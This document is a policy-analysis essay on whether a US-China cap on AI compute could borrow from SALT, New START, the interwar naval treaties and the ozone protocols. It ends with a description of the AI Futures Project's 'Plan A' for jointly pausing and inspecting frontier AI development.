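| 2,400 delivery vehicles | 2,283 (room for 117) | 2,504 (104 over) |
| 2,250 delivery vehicles, from January 1981 | 2,283 (33 over) | 2,504 (254 over) |
| 1,320 MIRVed missiles and bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,049 (room for 271) | 752 (room for 568) |
| 1,200 MIRVed missiles alone | 1,046 (room for 154) | 752 (room for 448) |

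The first ceiling on delivery vehicles was between the two countries' holdings, so the Soviet Union, which had more, had to cut while the United States could still build. The second was below both countries' holdings, and the Soviet Union had to cut almost eight times as many vehicles as the United States. The limits on MIRVed missiles were above both countries' holdings, and the Soviet Union had about three times as much room to build as the United States under the limit of 1,200.

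The Soviets were already using that room, going from 704 MIRVed missiles in November 1978 to 752 by the following June, while the American total stayed at 1,046. At that pace they would have reached 1,200 in about six years, shortly before the treaty was due to end. The Senate never voted on SALT II, but both countries observed its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

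Two countries with the same number of missiles could still have unequal forces. Kissinger (1974), in *The Vladivostok Agreement*, cited a projection that by 1985 the United States would have about 11,000 warheads and the Soviet Union 8,000 or 9,000. The Soviets had about twice the American throw weight, which the agreement did not directly limit. Each government could therefore tell its critics that it was still ahead in something. A compute cap could leave the United States with similar advantages, such as better models or more efficient algorithms, even after China had as many chips.

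### The complaint that the ceilings allowed a build-up

When Ford presented the Vladivostok limits to the press in December 1974, the first questioner said the pact "permits the nuclear build-up to go ahead". Ford replied that it put a cap on future build-ups. Another reporter asked whether he meant to stay below the ceiling or try to reach it. Ford said the United States would stay below it, but added that "we do have an obligation to stay up to that ceiling", according to the White House's *Press Conference No. 5 of the President of the United States* (1974).

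The critics had good evidence about American plans. Aviation Week (1974) said in an editorial that the accord let both countries do "pretty much what they already contemplated". The administration said much the same about American delivery vehicles in its own fact sheet, and Kissinger acknowledged that he had matched the MIRV limit to a minimum American program. Jackson wanted Congress to send the accord back for renegotiation because he considered the ceilings too high, according to a December 1974 news report in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive.

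Kissinger answered that the ceilings should be compared with what would have happened without a deal. He said the Soviets would have to cut their forces by about 5%, and that without the ceilings they might build between 11,000 and 20,000 warheads. Each side would also know the most the other could deploy, so neither would have to build for the worst case it could imagine. He thought lower ceilings would have required a large and expensive American build-up first, to give Moscow a reason to agree.

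His forecast is hard to test, since it came from an administration defending its own deal and its upper figure was almost twice its lower one. The argument about predictability is better, because a government that knows its rival must stop at 1,320 MIRVed missiles can plan for that number. But this helps only with the weapons and features that the parties agree to count. The Pentagon history reports the criticism that SALT made the arms race worse, because both countries could still put more warheads on each missile and improve their accuracy. A Soviet force that stayed within every ceiling could therefore become more dangerous to American silos. James Schlesinger, the defense secretary, had pressed for limits on throw weight for this reason, though he supported the Vladivostok deal without them.

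A compute agreement would be meant partly to let China build up. American planners would have to consider how fast China could reach the ceiling, but they would at least know where it had to stop. Ford's "obligation" also points to a risk that governments will treat headroom as a spending target, because they may feel they have to use whatever a rival is allowed. That pressure would add little while AI companies are buying chips for commercial reasons, but it could matter if demand fell.

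### New START

The New START treaty, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in April 2010, set equal ceilings that lay mostly between the two countries' holdings. It gave both sides seven years from its entry into force on February 5, 2011, to meet three limits, and each could choose its own mix of weapons within them, according to the U.S. State Department. The two governments' declarations for the first day show how differently the limits affected them:

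| Ceiling for each side | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 1,550 deployed warheads | 1,800 (250 over) | 1,537 (room for 13) |
| 700 deployed missiles and bombers | 882 (182 over) | 521 (room for 179) |
| 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not | 1,124 (324 over) | 865 (65 over) |

Russia had to cut only under the third limit, and it could do so largely by disposing of old equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *New START Aggregate Numbers Released* found that Russia's 344 non-deployed systems were mainly retired intercontinental missiles. The United States had to reduce all three totals. It had more deployed missiles and bombers than Russia and agreed to cut them by a fifth, while Russia could have increased its own number by a third.

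Senators knew about this imbalance before they voted. In a speech that Vote Smart reproduces under the title of an unrelated bill, the *SBIR/STTR Reauthorization Act of 1999*, one of them cited Keith Payne, a former Pentagon official. Payne had argued that the limits would have little real effect on Russia because its aging launchers had already fallen below them. Another senator said in the Congressional Record that going from 1,600 delivery vehicles to 700 would give the Russians "an immense advantage". This overstated the cut, since the United States had only 882 deployed. Senator John Thune proposed raising the limit to 720, but it stayed at 700.

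Supporters replied that the United States did not need more delivery vehicles. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Talking Point on the Thune and Inhofe Amendments* (2010) cited the US military's judgment that 700 were enough, and the State Department said the limits came from analysis by Defense Department planners. On December 22, 2010, the Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26, six more than the required two thirds. The debate appears in the Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010).

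After the first data came out, Collina (2011) wrote in *It's Official* that Russia had been retiring old missiles anyway, but that the treaty gave Moscow the confidence to continue by making future American force levels predictable. He also warned that Russia could now build up to the limits, and called for a new treaty with lower ones.

The later declarations show what Russia did with its room:

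| Date | US deployed missiles and bombers | Russian deployed missiles and bombers | US warheads | Russian warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2011 | 882 | 521 | 1,800 | 1,537 |
| March 2013 | 792 | 492 | 1,654 | 1,480 |
| September 2014 | 794 | 528 | 1,642 | 1,643 |
| September 2022 | 659 | 540 | 1,420 | 1,549 |

Russia never came close to 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Its total fell at first, then recovered, and by September 2022, a few months before Moscow suspended its participation, it was only 19 higher than at the start. The gap between the two countries shrank from 361 to 119, and American cuts account for more than nine tenths of that change. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START* says Russia was retiring many old systems while it brought in new ones, so much of what it built replaced what it retired. Collina's explanation, that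 the treaty reassured Moscow, also fits the data, which can't show which mattered more.

The warhead figures weaken Payne's objection because they show that the treaty did restrain Russia on warheads, even though Russia was under the 1,550 limit on the first day. Russia was above the limit again by September 2011, as the Federation of American Scientists' *New START Data* reported, and it had 1,643 warheads three years later. It therefore had to remove at least 93 before the deadline in February 2018. Both countries declared then that they had met the limits, according to *After Seven Years of Implementation, New START Treaty Enters Into Effect* (Kristensen 2018). In September 2022 Russia was one warhead below the ceiling.

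### What carries over to compute

Both countries valued the right to equal forces even when they did not plan to use it. Washington insisted on the right to launchers it did not intend to build, and Moscow used little of the room that New START gave it to add missiles and bombers. Beijing might likewise value an equal ceiling that its chip industry could not reach for years. New START also shows that two thirds of the Senate can accept an equal ceiling that requires the United States to cut its forces and leaves its rival room to grow.

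The nuclear rivals, however, were much closer to parity than the United States and China are in compute, where the United States has about seven times as much. In 1974 the Soviet Union had about 9% more delivery vehicles than the United States. In 2011 the United States had 1.7 times as many deployed missiles and bombers as Russia and 1.2 times as many warheads. If the United States had held a sevenfold lead in 1974, its 2,300 delivery vehicles would have compared with about 330 for its rival, and a ceiling of 2,400 would have let the rival add more than 2,000. It is hard to imagine Ford defending that as a cap on the arms race. MIRVs in the early 1970s are a closer match, since the Soviet Union started with none, but the United States could also keep building them for several years.

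Nuclear forces also changed slowly enough for negotiators to choose a number and keep it for a decade. American planners in 1974 knew how many MIRVed missiles they wanted in 1983 and could set a ceiling slightly below that number. Compute that grows 2.5-fold a year increases almost 4,000-fold in nine years, and no government or company has a compute plan that far ahead on which to base a ceiling.

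The biggest difference is how much an additional unit is worth. A nuclear force large enough to survive an attack and still destroy its targets gains little from more missiles. Kissinger argued that once land-based missiles were vulnerable, "a difference of a few hundred MIRVs is not decisive", and that it hardly mattered whether the overall ceiling was 2,400 or 2,000. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, the American side told Brezhnev at Vladivostok that a choice between 200 and 300 heavy MIRVed missiles would make no strategic difference but would matter politically in the United States. Both sides could therefore accept lower numbers to reach an agreement.

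Nobody has identified a similar point for compute. Twice as many chips can run twice as many copies of a model or twice as many experiments, even if each doubling improves the best model by less than the one before. American officials could defend New START by saying the military needed only 700 delivery vehicles. To defend a compute ceiling the same way, they would have to tell companies that still want to buy more chips how many the country needs.

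## Japan's demand for a common upper limit and the end of the naval treaties

In October 1934, forty years before the Soviet Union got equal ceilings from the United States, Japan proposed the same limit on total tonnage for every navy. This would have replaced treaties that held most of Japan's fleet to between 60% and 70% of the American one. The United States and Britain refused, Japan left the treaty system, and from 1937 the world's three largest navies had no limit on their total size.

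### The ratios of 1922 and 1930

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 capped fleets by tonnage. The United States and the British Empire could each have 525,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and Japan could have 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3, according to the British foreign ministry's official text (FCDO, 1924). The limits on aircraft carriers kept the same ratio, with 135,000 tons each for the Americans and British and 81,000 for Japan, according to a history by the U.S. Navy.

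The treaty left Japan slightly better off than a freeze would have. When the talks began, Japan had 55% as many capital ships as the United States but only 18% of its GDP, according to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*. The navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, accepted limits because the Americans would have to shrink their fleet too, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. His chief naval aide thought war with the United States was inevitable and wanted to prepare for it as thoroughly as possible. Because American shipyards could outbuild Japan's indefinitely, Japan had reason to want both a treaty and a larger quota.

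The Japanese navy wanted 70% of the American tonnage. Its planners assumed that a fleet crossing the Pacific would have to be 50% larger than the defending fleet to win. The American fleet would be 43% larger than Japan's if Japan had 70% of its tonnage, and 67% larger if Japan had 60%. The rule was crude and assumed that the Americans would send their whole fleet, but it led the navy to see those ten percentage points as the difference between winning and losing. The treaty did compensate Japan by barring new fortifications in parts of the Pacific, so an American fleet would have had no strong base near Japan.

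The London Naval Treaty of 1930 added limits on smaller ships:

| Ships | Treaty | Japan's limit as a share of the American limit |
|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | Washington, 1922 | 60% |
| Aircraft carriers | Washington, 1922 | 60% |
| Heavy cruisers | London, 1930 | 60% |
| Light cruisers | London, 1930 | 70% |
| Destroyers | London, 1930 | 70% |
| Submarines | London, 1930 | 100% |

Japan's share across all the classes limited in 1930 was about 70%, according to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*. But the parties also agreed not to start any replacement battleships until the end of 1936, according to the treaty text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. Until then, heavy cruisers were the most powerful gun ships they could build, and Japan's share in that class was still 60%. Admiral Kato Hiroharu, the chief of the naval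 staff, tried to get the emperor to block the treaty. The navy then accused the government of violating the emperor's right of supreme command by signing it.

Washington would accept an equal ceiling in a class where it was not ahead, as the case of submarines shows. Japan had more submarines than the limit allowed, and *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman* records that in 1936 Tokyo was preparing to invoke an exception to keep the excess.

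### What Japan proposed in 1934

At the end of 1933, Japan was only 600 tons below its treaty limit, while the United States was 157,280 tons below its own, according to Hall (1982) in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*. The American shortfall equalled half of Japan's total allowance for capital ships.

Japan's position under the treaties was better in practice than on paper as long as the Americans left so much room unused. If a treaty allows the leader 100 units and the trailing power 70, but the leader builds only 80, the trailing power has 88% of the leader's strength. That figure drops to 70% if the leader fills its quota, although nobody has changed or broken the treaty. The Roosevelt administration began rebuilding the American fleet in 1933. Japan ordered ships that year to offset the new American ones, but it had no room under the treaties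 to respond to the next American program.

Japan's demands grew over the same period. At the Geneva disarmament conference in 1932, it asked for 8 tons of battleships for every 11 American tons, 10 tons of heavy cruisers for every 12, and equality in everything else. Within a year, a senior admiral told the American naval attaché in Tokyo that Japan would demand parity in 1935 and leave the talks if refused.

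Rear Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto presented the new plan in London in October 1934. Hall describes its main terms:

- A "common upper limit" on total tonnage would apply to every navy. Any country could build up to it, though Japan expected the smaller powers to build only what they needed.
- The parties would ideally abolish "offensive" ships, which Japan defined as battleships, aircraft carriers and heavy cruisers. If that was impossible, they would reduce them.
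- Submarines and the smaller surface ships would count as defensive. Unless the others gave up battleships, Japan wanted as much as 120,000 tons of submarines, more than twice its limit under the London Treaty.

Yamamoto told reporters that every country should have equal rights regardless of the length of its coastline or sea routes, according to Papers Past's *Naval Parleys*.

The height of the limit mattered as much as its equality. According to a statement to the US Senate on the 1936 treaty, reproduced by ibiblio, Japan's plan would turn the 5-5-3 ratio into either 3-3-3 or 5-5-5. For capital ships, 3-3-3 meant that the United States and Britain would each scrap 210,000 tons, 40% of their allowance, while Japan scrapped nothing. At 5-5-5, nobody would scrap anything, and Japan could add 210,000 tons, or six battleships of the largest size the treaty permitted. Japan wanted a low limit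 that left no room to grow. At the 1935 conference, it asked for one somewhat below the size of its own fleet, so that all three navies would shrink and the two largest would shrink most.

### Equal tonnage and equal security

Norman Davis, who led the American delegation, gave the full American answer on the day the Japanese walked out. In *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*, he agreed with Japan that the aim was equal security, but he defined this as each country having the stronger defense in its own waters. That depends on distance, bases, coastlines, air and land forces and overseas possessions as well as on ships. He argued that navies therefore had to differ in size, because a country already protected by geography would have far more than it needed for defense if it had an equal fleet.

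Britain had the stronger version of this argument. For example, a British fleet of 100 units that had to keep 40 in Europe could send 60 to the Far East, matching the 60 that a 5:3 ratio would allow Japan. If Japan also had 100, it would outnumber the British squadron by 100 to 60. According to an account in Papers Past, the British delegates' final reply rejected the theory that naval needs are purely relative and that a country can strip some territories of defenses to concentrate its fleet elsewhere.

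The Japanese more or less conceded the point for Britain, offering to let it exceed the common limit because of its greater responsibilities, but they would not give up parity with the United States. The United States also had two coasts, but as Hall notes, it could easily concentrate its entire fleet in the Pacific. At 5:3 that fleet would outnumber Japan's by two thirds. Davis feared that with equal fleets the United States would lose the ability to defend Alaska, the Philippines and possibly Hawaii. But the Japanese had grasped that any fleet able to defend the Philippines could also attack Japan. No ratio could give both countries what they regarded as security. Davis claimed that the existing one came as close as was humanly possible, but he was judging it by what the United States needed.

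Davis said that the difference between offensive and defensive ships lay entirely in how a navy used them. But Japan's list of offensive ships had some basis, because those ships could carry a war across an ocean. The list included aircraft carriers, which Yamamoto himself sent to attack Pearl Harbor seven years later.

American negotiators could similarly argue that an equal compute total would leave the United States with less for its own research and defense, because its data centers serve customers around the world. The reply about the Pacific fleet would apply here too, since a data center can switch to other work much faster than a navy can move between oceans.

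### From the London talks to the walkout

The Americans proposed cutting every navy by 20%, which would have preserved the ratio, and were prepared to settle for existing levels. The British sought a compromise. In November they offered Japan a treaty that would recognize equal sovereign rights in its preamble but keep building programs at existing levels, according to the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*. Japan declined, and its ambassador in London, Tsuneo Matsudaira, explained that it could not accept nominal equality alongside a binding obligation to keep the old ratios.

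He also told Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, that he was satisfied Japan would never build up to a common limit if the others agreed to one. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation in the Prime Minister's Office* (1934) records his remark that parity in principle would make "a tremendous difference in Japan". Both governments said they expected Japan to stay below an equal limit, but the British wanted a promise and the Japanese would not give one. Brezhnev's offer to the Americans in 1974 carried a similar condition.

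At the end of November the British went further. Neville Chamberlain, then chancellor of the exchequer, worried more about Germany and wanted to postpone trouble in the Pacific. Under his guidance, a cabinet committee worked out a "sloping line" that would let Japan close the gap with Britain slowly until 1942 and much faster after that. The declarations of building programs would not be legally binding. The British kept this from the Americans, who would certainly have objected. Yamamoto discussed the technical details in December, but he had no instructions from Tokyo.

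The State Department wanted the Japanese to go home with nothing because it feared that any concession would let the militarists in Tokyo claim a diplomatic victory. On December 29, 1934, Japan gave the two years' notice required to end the Washington Treaty. The London Treaty was due to expire when that notice period ended. In October 1935 Tokyo formally rejected the idea of declared building programs.

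The five powers met in London that December because the treaties required a conference. No other delegation would accept the common upper limit even as a basis for negotiation, and the Japanese delegation left on January 15, 1936. Its spokesman blamed the withdrawal on the other powers' refusal to concede equality. According to Papers Past's *Japan Withdraws*, he said Japan did not intend to build up to the British and American level, but that American construction up to the treaty limits caused uneasiness.

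The United States, Britain and France then signed a treaty that limited the size of individual ships but not how many a country could have. Britain had already approved a program of seven battleships, four aircraft carriers and twenty cruisers. Japan designed the Yamato class of battleships, which at 66,000 tons were nearly twice the old maximum, and denied rumors that it was planning such ships. According to Papers Past's *The Withdrawal*, the naval journalist Hector Bywater predicted that Japan's withdrawal would inevitably lead the Americans to complete their own program, which would give them the world's greatest navy by 1942.

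### Why Japan left

Japanese negotiators blamed the ratio, and many Japanese clearly resented it. At the end of 1934 the American embassy in Tokyo reported that the public was determined to have naval equality at any cost, according to the U.S. State Department's *List of Papers*. Davis told the Japanese that he could not see how a smaller navy hurt their prestige, since the American army was smaller than Japan's. But the Americans had chosen to have a small army, and no treaty required them to keep it small. Tokyo also wanted the freedom to build. Japan had lived with the ratio for twelve years, and if prestige had been the only problem, Britain's recognition of equal rights should have largely solved it.

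The timing better fits an explanation from Japanese politics. In June 1934 every Japanese naval officer ranked captain or above signed a petition to end the Washington Treaty. By September 7, more than a month before Yamamoto reached London, the government had decided to end it by the end of the year, according to the American naval attaché. A Japanese captain told the same attaché that no delegate who accepted the old ratio could go home and live, and assassinations had indeed followed the treaty of 1930. The foreign ministry was more flexible. Its minister, Koki Hirota, said in late September that Japan had no intention whatever of building a navy equal to the British or American one, according to *The Chargé in Japan (Neville) to the Secretary of State*. But the navy was now making naval policy, so his assurance meant little.

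Japan's aims in China made any concession more dangerous. Its army had seized Manchuria in 1931, and a Japanese fleet that could keep the Americans out of the western Pacific would have protected further conquests as well as the home islands. *Naval Problems* (1934), an editorial in New Zealand's *Otago Daily Times*, argued that nobody could judge the naval plan without asking what kind of navy Japan wanted for its Far East policy. It cited reports that Tokyo had told its delegates to keep that subject out of the talks. British officials considered a non-aggression pact but doubted that Japan would ever accept guarantees for China.

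The American refusal to give Japan any room may also have destroyed a chance of agreement. Robert Craigie, the British official who handled most of the negotiations, thought moderates in Tokyo still wanted a deal and that an open Anglo-American front would weaken them. Japan's rejection of even the later British proposals counts against his view, but it is inconclusive because everyone knew the Americans would veto a higher Japanese ratio. Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald thought instead that the Japanese needed no concessions and only wanted to show that Yamamoto had stood his ground to the end.

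By the autumn of 1934, probably nothing short of real parity would have kept Japan in the treaties. An earlier concession would have had a better chance. In 1932 Japan requested a battleship ratio of 73%, close to what its navy had wanted since the 1920s, and the Americans could have granted something like it because they were leaving much of their own quota unused. It is impossible to know whether the navy would then have stopped asking for more, and the army was already in Manchuria by 1932.

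The Americans rejected Japan's demand because they could do without a treaty. Stanley Hornbeck, who ran the State Department's Far Eastern division, wrote in early 1934 that the United States could view the cancellation of the conference "with equanimity". It had the money and the shipyards to keep its lead over Japan in an open race, and shipbuilding would create jobs during the Depression. The United States had no such advantage in the 1970s, when the Soviet Union was already building missiles faster. This suggests that a leader will concede equality when the other side can reach it anyway, which is a bad sign for an equal compute ceiling while the United States is so far ahead of China.

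### Could Japan have filled an equal ceiling?

Japan's record under the old limits suggests that it would have tried to build up to a common limit. It built to within 600 tons of its quota with an economy that had been less than a fifth the size of America's in 1921. But reaching the 5-5-5 level would have taken 210,000 tons of new capital ships, as well as carriers and cruisers. After the treaties lapsed, Japan completed two battleships, the Yamato and the Musashi, totaling 132,000 tons by Hall's figure. It could have built more if it had spent less on carriers, so this total doesn't show the most its yards could have produced.

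The unlimited race went badly for Japan once the United States joined it in earnest. In 1940 Congress approved a 70% expansion of the American fleet. At the end of 1941 the Japanese navy was about 70% as large as the American one, the proportion it had always wanted, but its planners expected this to fall to about 30% by 1944. The treaty ratio that Japanese officers hated would have prevented this decline for as long as both sides kept to it.

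For most of the treaty period, the Americans and British did not build up to their limits. During the first four years of the London Treaty, they kept their cruisers, destroyers and submarines almost exactly at the earlier levels, well below the limits. According to Hall, neither government expected a war soon, both were short of money, and ships built later would be more modern. They also thought the next conference might lower the limits, which would make new ships a waste. They did not share Gerald Ford's view that a country has an obligation to build up to its ceiling. They began to rearm in 1934 because they saw new threats from Japan and Germany, and the unused quota then let the Americans build many ships without breaking any treaty.

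Japan's weaker industry also helps explain why it asked for a low limit. The American embassy read a letter from Shigeru Yoshida, a former vice foreign minister, as a hint that budgets might be the controlling factor in Japanese policy. A high limit would have allowed Japan an expensive fleet that it might never finish, whereas a low one would have given it parity at once by making the Americans scrap ships. If China's chipmakers could not fill a common ceiling of 20 million H100-equivalents, Beijing might likewise ask for a ceiling near the 2 million it had at the end of 2025. The United States, which refused to scrap 40% of its battleships in 1934, would then have to take out of use six of every seven chips it had at the end of 2025.

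## Schedules in which the leader waits while the trailing power builds

China could also reach parity if the United States stopped adding chips and waited, without switching any off. Under phased convergence, a treaty holds the leader at its present level and raises the trailing power's limit on set dates until the two are equal. British officials drafted an early version, the "sloping line", for the Japanese navy in 1934.

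### The parts of a schedule

A full schedule has four parts:

- During the standstill, the leader may replace old chips but may not add to its total.
- During the build-up, the trailing power may grow, up to a limit that rises on set dates.
- The crossover is the day on which the two have equal amounts.
- From then on, a common ceiling applies to both.

An equal ceiling at the leader's current level would have the same result as a schedule if the trailing power built as fast as it could. But a schedule also controls the pace, for example by limiting the trailing power to a certain amount in the second year and making the next increase depend on inspections.

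Suppose again that the leader has 100 units of compute and the trailing power has 10. If no intermediate limit slows the trailing power, it reaches the crossover at the same time as it would have reached an equal ceiling of 100. That takes about 2.5 years if its compute grows 2.5-fold a year, or 5.7 years if it grows 1.5-fold a year.

| Years from the start | Leader | Trailing power, growing 2.5-fold | Trailing power, growing 1.5-fold | Leader with no agreement |
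|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 25 | 15 | 250 |
| 2 | 100 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 625 |
| 2.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 51 | 3,900 |
| 5.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 18,000 |

Most of the catching up happens near the end. If its compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the trailing power needs 1.8 years to reach 50 units and only nine more months to reach 100. A leader that started to have doubts when the trailing power had half as much compute would have nine months to act on them.

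The more slowly the trailing power builds, the more growth the leader gives up while it waits. If its rival takes 5.7 years to catch up, the leader forgoes 180-fold growth. US export controls slow China's build-up, so they would also prolong the American wait. To avoid an open-ended wait, negotiators could set a date after which the leader may build again, whether or not its rival has caught up. If that date came after three years, a trailing power growing 1.5-fold a year would have only 34 units when the leader resumed.

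Even with equal stocks, the two powers might not be equally able to build more. In the year before the crossover, the faster-growing trailing power adds 60 units, while the leader only replaces old chips. If the agreement collapsed the day after the crossover, the trailing power would probably pull ahead, unless the leader's chipmakers had kept their factories busy by supplying the trailing power's build-up.

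### The commitment problem

During the standstill, the leader gives up its advantage in exchange for the trailing power's promise to stop at 100 units, but nobody can test that promise until the advantage is gone.

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) showed that two governments can fail to reach a deal that both would prefer to a fight, even when they agree about each other's strength. A rising power may sincerely promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing forces it to keep the promise later. The problem is worse when they are bargaining over a source of power. One of Fearon's examples is Finland, which refused in 1939 to give the Soviet Union a few small islands because it feared that losing them would make the next Soviet demand harder to resist. Compute is also a source of power, since a country can use it to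 improve its weapons, economy and next generation of AI.

Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traced several such failures to large, rapid shifts in power. A simplified version of his model shows why the speed of a schedule matters. Suppose that the two countries divide a benefit worth 1 each year, and that each values next year's benefit at δ times this year's. If the leader refuses the deal and races, it expects a share p of the benefit from then on, but the race destroys a fraction d of everything. If it waits a year, its bargaining strength falls and it can secure only a share q. The most the trailing power can offer for that year of waiting is the whole benefit, which is 1. The leader therefore refuses when

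p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − δ) > 1 + δq(1 − d) ÷ (1 − δ)

which simplifies to

(1 − d)(p − δq) > 1 − δ.

If the leader's strength falls in several yearly steps, this condition applies to each step. With δ at 0.9 and a leader whose share would fall from 0.9 to 0.5, the danger of the race has to be at least this large for the leader to accept:

| Length of the schedule | Smallest loss from racing at which the leader accepts |
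|---|---|
| 1 year | 78% |
| 5 years | 38% |
| 20 years | 7% |

The inputs are invented, and they favour a deal because under them the trailing power can hand over the entire benefit while it catches up. But they illustrate what the two sides would argue about. An American government that sees little danger in the race could accept only a very slow schedule. To accept parity within five years, it would have to expect the race to destroy more than a third of what both countries stand to gain.

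The trailing power faces a commitment problem too, since the leader could end the standstill early. But the trailing power has less to lose, because it keeps whatever it has built.

### Making the promises easier to keep

Negotiators could divide the build-up into steps and make each one conditional on compliance. China might go from 10 units to 25, then to 50 and 75, with inspectors checking its declarations before every increase. If they found hidden chips at the second step, the United States would still have twice China's declared compute. The parties would also need to decide whether steps go ahead by default. If both governments had to approve every step, Washington could withhold its approval and keep the ratio at four to one. If steps went ahead unless inspectors proved a violation, Beijing could benefit from delaying the inspectors. Steps protect the leader least after the last one,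 when it has no further increase to withhold. It would then have some leverage only if the trailing power still depended on it for replacement chips or factory equipment.

Partial convergence would stop the build-up before parity. If the leader's share in the model fell only to 0.7 over five years, the leader would accept the deal at an expected loss of 21% instead of 38%. A trailing power allowed 50 units would reach that limit in 1.8 years at 2.5-fold growth. But it would then be held to half the leader's compute, a lower ratio than the 60% that Japanese officers hated. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expect China to reject any agreement on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They recommend that Washington be ready to threaten to throttle trade.

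Threats can make refusing a deal worse for China, but they don't reassure an American government about what China will do after the crossover. Concessions on other issues could help reassure it if China made them early and could not take them back. During the standstill, for example, China might settle a trade dispute or open a market to American firms. A promise of future cooperation would help less, since it would have the same weakness as the promise to stop at the ceiling.

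### What happened under the ozone treaties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 put developing countries on a later schedule than rich ones for limiting CFCs, ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Article 5 let developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year delay compliance for ten years, provided they stayed below that amount in the meantime. Americans used more than a kilogram each a year. For China, with about 1.1 billion people, the limit was 330,000 tons a year, roughly what the United States was using and several times what China was using.

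Despite that generous headroom, China and India did not join until 1991 and 1992, after the other parties had agreed to create a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. In the amended Article 5, the parties acknowledged that these countries' ability to comply would depend on that money and on access to the new technology, so the payments and the cuts were supposed to proceed together.

The Kigali Amendment of 2016 used the same approach for HFCs, which replaced CFCs and turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases:

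| | CFCs, developed countries | CFCs, developing countries | HFCs, most developed countries | HFCs, China and most developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years that set the baseline | 1986 | 1995–1997 | 2011–2013 | 2020–2022 |
| No growth above the baseline | from mid-1989 | from mid-1999 | none | from 2024 |
| First cut in the final schedule | 75% by 1994 | 50% by 2005 | 10% by 2019 | 10% by 2029 |
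| Last cut | 100% by 1996 | 100% by 2010 | 85% by 2036 | 80% by 2045 |

China built up its CFC production first and cut it later. It had become the world's largest producer by the time the rich countries stopped using CFCs, and it closed nearly all its remaining production in mid-2007, two and a half years early. The ban was later breached. Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China*, used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to show that the region's yearly emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 7,000 tons between 2008–2012 and 2014–2017. Emissions fell again once the discovery became public. The scientists found the breach without entering China, but this method wouldn't work for hidden chips, which release nothing into the air that a neighbouring country could measure.

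The choice of baseline years mattered a great deal. Rich countries could not inflate their CFC baseline, because 1986 was over before anyone signed. China's HFC baseline period, 2020 to 2022, began more than three years after negotiators chose it, so Chinese producers knew that higher output in those years would mean higher limits later. Each extra ton in that period adds a third of a ton to the average, which allows about 5.5 extra tons in total between 2024 and 2044 under the Kigali timetable.

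Chinese companies had an even stronger incentive, because Beijing later divided the national quota according to what each had produced in the baseline years. Chinese trade press described a price war in those years, with refrigerant makers selling at or below cost to win a larger share. Prices rose sharply once the quotas took effect. This is good evidence that companies competed for quota, but weaker evidence that China's total was much higher than it would otherwise have been, because producers were partly taking sales from each other and the pandemic disrupted demand. A compute schedule could avoid the problem by setting the trailing power's limits in H100-equivalents from the start, rather than basing them on what it has in some future year.

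The ozone treaties show that a trailing country can accept limits that start later and then largely keep to them. They are much weaker evidence on the commitment problem, because Chinese refrigerators did not threaten the United States and American companies could sell the substitutes. The CFC schedules also ended at zero for everyone, whereas a compute schedule would leave two rivals with large and equal stocks.

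### How Plan A would work

The most detailed published plan for letting China catch up in AI is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project released in July 2026. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes it as basically an arms control deal. *AI 2040* lays out the plan as a year-by-year scenario and calls it a recommendation, "not a prediction". In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, described four principles: slow AI research down, make it public, spread AI widely, and keep the progress reversible. The authors give something like Plan A a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does happen.

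The plan is meant to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves too fast for people to control. Without a deal, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 in the scenario, according to *AI 2040*. Instead, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains how they would put it into practice:

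1. They take joint control of the supply of new chips. Factories ship only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both countries check the shipments.
2. They find the existing chips. Most are in data centers too large to hide, and sales records lead to the others. The authors expect to locate 98.5% of the total.
3. They move these chips, and all new ones, into licensed data centers that the other side can inspect.
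4. They set a common ceiling on what AI systems may be able to do, and raise it at the same time and at the same rate.

Existing companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, keep training models below the ceiling. They resume building stronger models in January 2030, once both governments are confident that nobody can steal them. In the mid-2030s the countries pause again, with AI about as capable as the best human experts. They use those systems to study how to make more powerful ones safe, and in the scenario superintelligence arrives in 2040. If they haven't solved the safety problem by then, the pause can continue.

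### What China would get

Plan A would give China the algorithms by requiring companies to publish how they train their models and what their research finds, though companies may keep customers' conversations private. The participating countries then decide together which algorithms are too dangerous to use. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that slower progress and open research would be enough to let other companies and countries catch up. In the scenario, dozens of companies reach the frontier. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese developers are about six and a half months behind. Under Plan A, they would no longer need to copy American models to keep up.

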